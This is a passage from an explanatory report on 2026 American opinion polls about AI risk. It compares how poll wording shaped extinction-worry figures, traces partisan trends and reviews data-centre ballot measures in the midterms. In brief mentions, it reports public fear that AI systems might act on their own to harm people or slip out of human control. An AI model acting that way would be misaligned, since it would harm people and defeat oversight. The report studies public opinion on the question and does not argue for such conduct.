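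Three polls followed in quick succession. In one, the research firm Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Headlines gave the total, 63 percent. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

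In the same poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) described the 17 percent as believing that AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity". That is a stronger claim than the one in the poll's published summary, because a person can be almost certain that AI *could* do something without expecting it to happen.

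CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that an even larger share worried that people would use AI to do harm. They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it. They were optimistic about AI's contribution to science and worried about jobs.

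*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026) found the highest level of concern, with 38 percent of respondents very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Most Americans therefore feared AI much as they would fear a weapon that people could misuse, whereas Musk and Bostrom had worried about a machine that nobody controlled.

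About 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This is consistent with the Politico poll, in which about half of Americans thought the AI leaders giving the warnings believed them, since a person can think an executive is honest about the danger and still distrust him for creating it. About 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and only 9 percent were opposed.

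### Why the figures do not make a trend

Someone who put these results in a row could easily conclude that fear of extinction had exploded in six months.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | Their concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said it was likely |
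| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Their concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The polls' questions differed. AI could "threaten" human survival without ending it, and it is much easier to agree that something "could potentially" happen than that it "will". A "moderate risk" has no fixed size, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could choose that answer, yet would tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely.

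The polls also handled uncertainty differently. In the YouGov survey, 18 percent said they were not sure, compared with about 2 percent in Quinnipiac's. Leaving out everyone who was unsure raises YouGov's figure from 45 percent to 54 percent, which closes about a third of the gap between the two polls.

Two polls from the same week in spring show how much results depend on the subject of the question. On 30 March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that 80 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. YouGov began its interviews the next day and found that 45 percent were concerned about extinction. The polls were too close together for any event to explain the 35-point gap. It would be just as mistaken to conclude from Quinnipiac's 80 percent in March and 73 percent in September that the public had calmed down over the summer.

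Polls on pausing AI are also hard to compare over time because their questions differ. In early April 2023, YouGov found that 69 percent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Its second poll randomly assigned people one of three wordings. Support was 57 percent for the question alone, 61 percent when it mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60 percent when it also included critics' arguments. These differences are small, but the 48 percent support in the later Politico poll does not show that support fell, because that poll asked about a pause with no time limit and included the statement that AI was already good enough.

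The number of options also affects poll results. Politico's respondents could choose only to pause or to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people who wanted a slowdown presumably chose a pause in Politico's poll because it was the nearest option.

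### Did the break-in change people's minds?

A pollster could separate the effect of the break-in from that of the September warnings only by asking the same question before the break-in, between the two, and after the warnings. No published poll seems to have asked about extinction at all three points. All three September polls came after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, when people had already heard about the incident, the insiders' warnings and the politicians' reactions.

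Quinnipiac University asked Americans in March and again in September whether AI would do more good or harm in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent expected more good, almost the same as in March. So the summer's events did not make people much more pessimistic about AI in general. But a break-in at a software company has little to do with daily life, and someone could become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their answer to this question.

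The political split began before the summer. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table gives the percentages from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which counts independents with the party they lean towards.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
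|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 50% | 49% |

The national figure jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to a higher level in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, and then stayed almost level. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and these changes cancelled each other out. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the latest interviews took place between 22 and 28 June, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Pew's question is broader than YouGov's, but the pattern is similar enough that liberals' fear of extinction had probably been rising before the summer too.

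Party loyalty plausibly affected how worried people were. Trump promoted AI and dismissed the warnings, which gave his opponents a reason to listen to them and his supporters a reason not to. By 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But loyalty can't fully explain people's views, since three in five Trump voters told Politico's pollsters that they saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

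Some evidence suggests that the September warnings had an effect. The headline on that poll described concern as rising quickly, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the same week's news. Even if concern rose that week, it is hard to say whether the break-in or the warnings caused it. Amodei cited the break-in as one of his reasons for wanting a slower pace, so many people probably heard about both from the same article. An experiment could separate their effects by telling one group about the break-in, giving another an insider's warning, and giving a third neither.

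### Data centres on the ballot

The midterm elections of 3 November tested whether concern about AI affected votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that voters across the country decided on measures to limit data centres in 41 local contests, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress, while well-funded groups that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories.

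Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 percent of respondents to an NBC News exit poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and 33 percent called them a major factor. The two results are compatible because Cygnal compared AI with other reasons for a vote, while NBC asked how much data centres mattered, and a voter can rate several issues highly. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy came first. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

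Fear of extinction played little visible part in this. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 American adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. It found that 65 percent opposed having one built in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans. The most common objection was damage to the environment, which 28 percent mentioned. Another 15 percent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent mentioned higher utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. As an example, the researchers quote a person who wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale.

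The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. But someone who had already decided to vote Democratic could have adopted the party's position during the campaign, so this doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote.

A data centre is much easier to picture than a superintelligence. Nazzaro and Frazin call data centres one of the only tangible signs of AI development, and a resident can hear one, read about the water it uses and vote against it. Some people may have voted against data centres to express a larger fear for which they had no other outlet. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, thinks data centres stood for people's fear of losing their livelihoods. However, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings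 Getting Hurt?* argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are two separate sources of hostility to AI. People's answers in their own words fit that view better, since most were about water, noise and money.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said the voters he heard from felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". He said they were not angry about any one thing AI was doing.

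General pessimism about AI lasted into November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters in the exit polls thought AI would do more harm than good. Quinnipiac had found similar results in March and September, though midterm voters are not typical of all adults. No pollster seems to have repeated September's questions about human survival between October and December, so nobody can yet tell whether the fear people expressed that month lasted after the news coverage faded.
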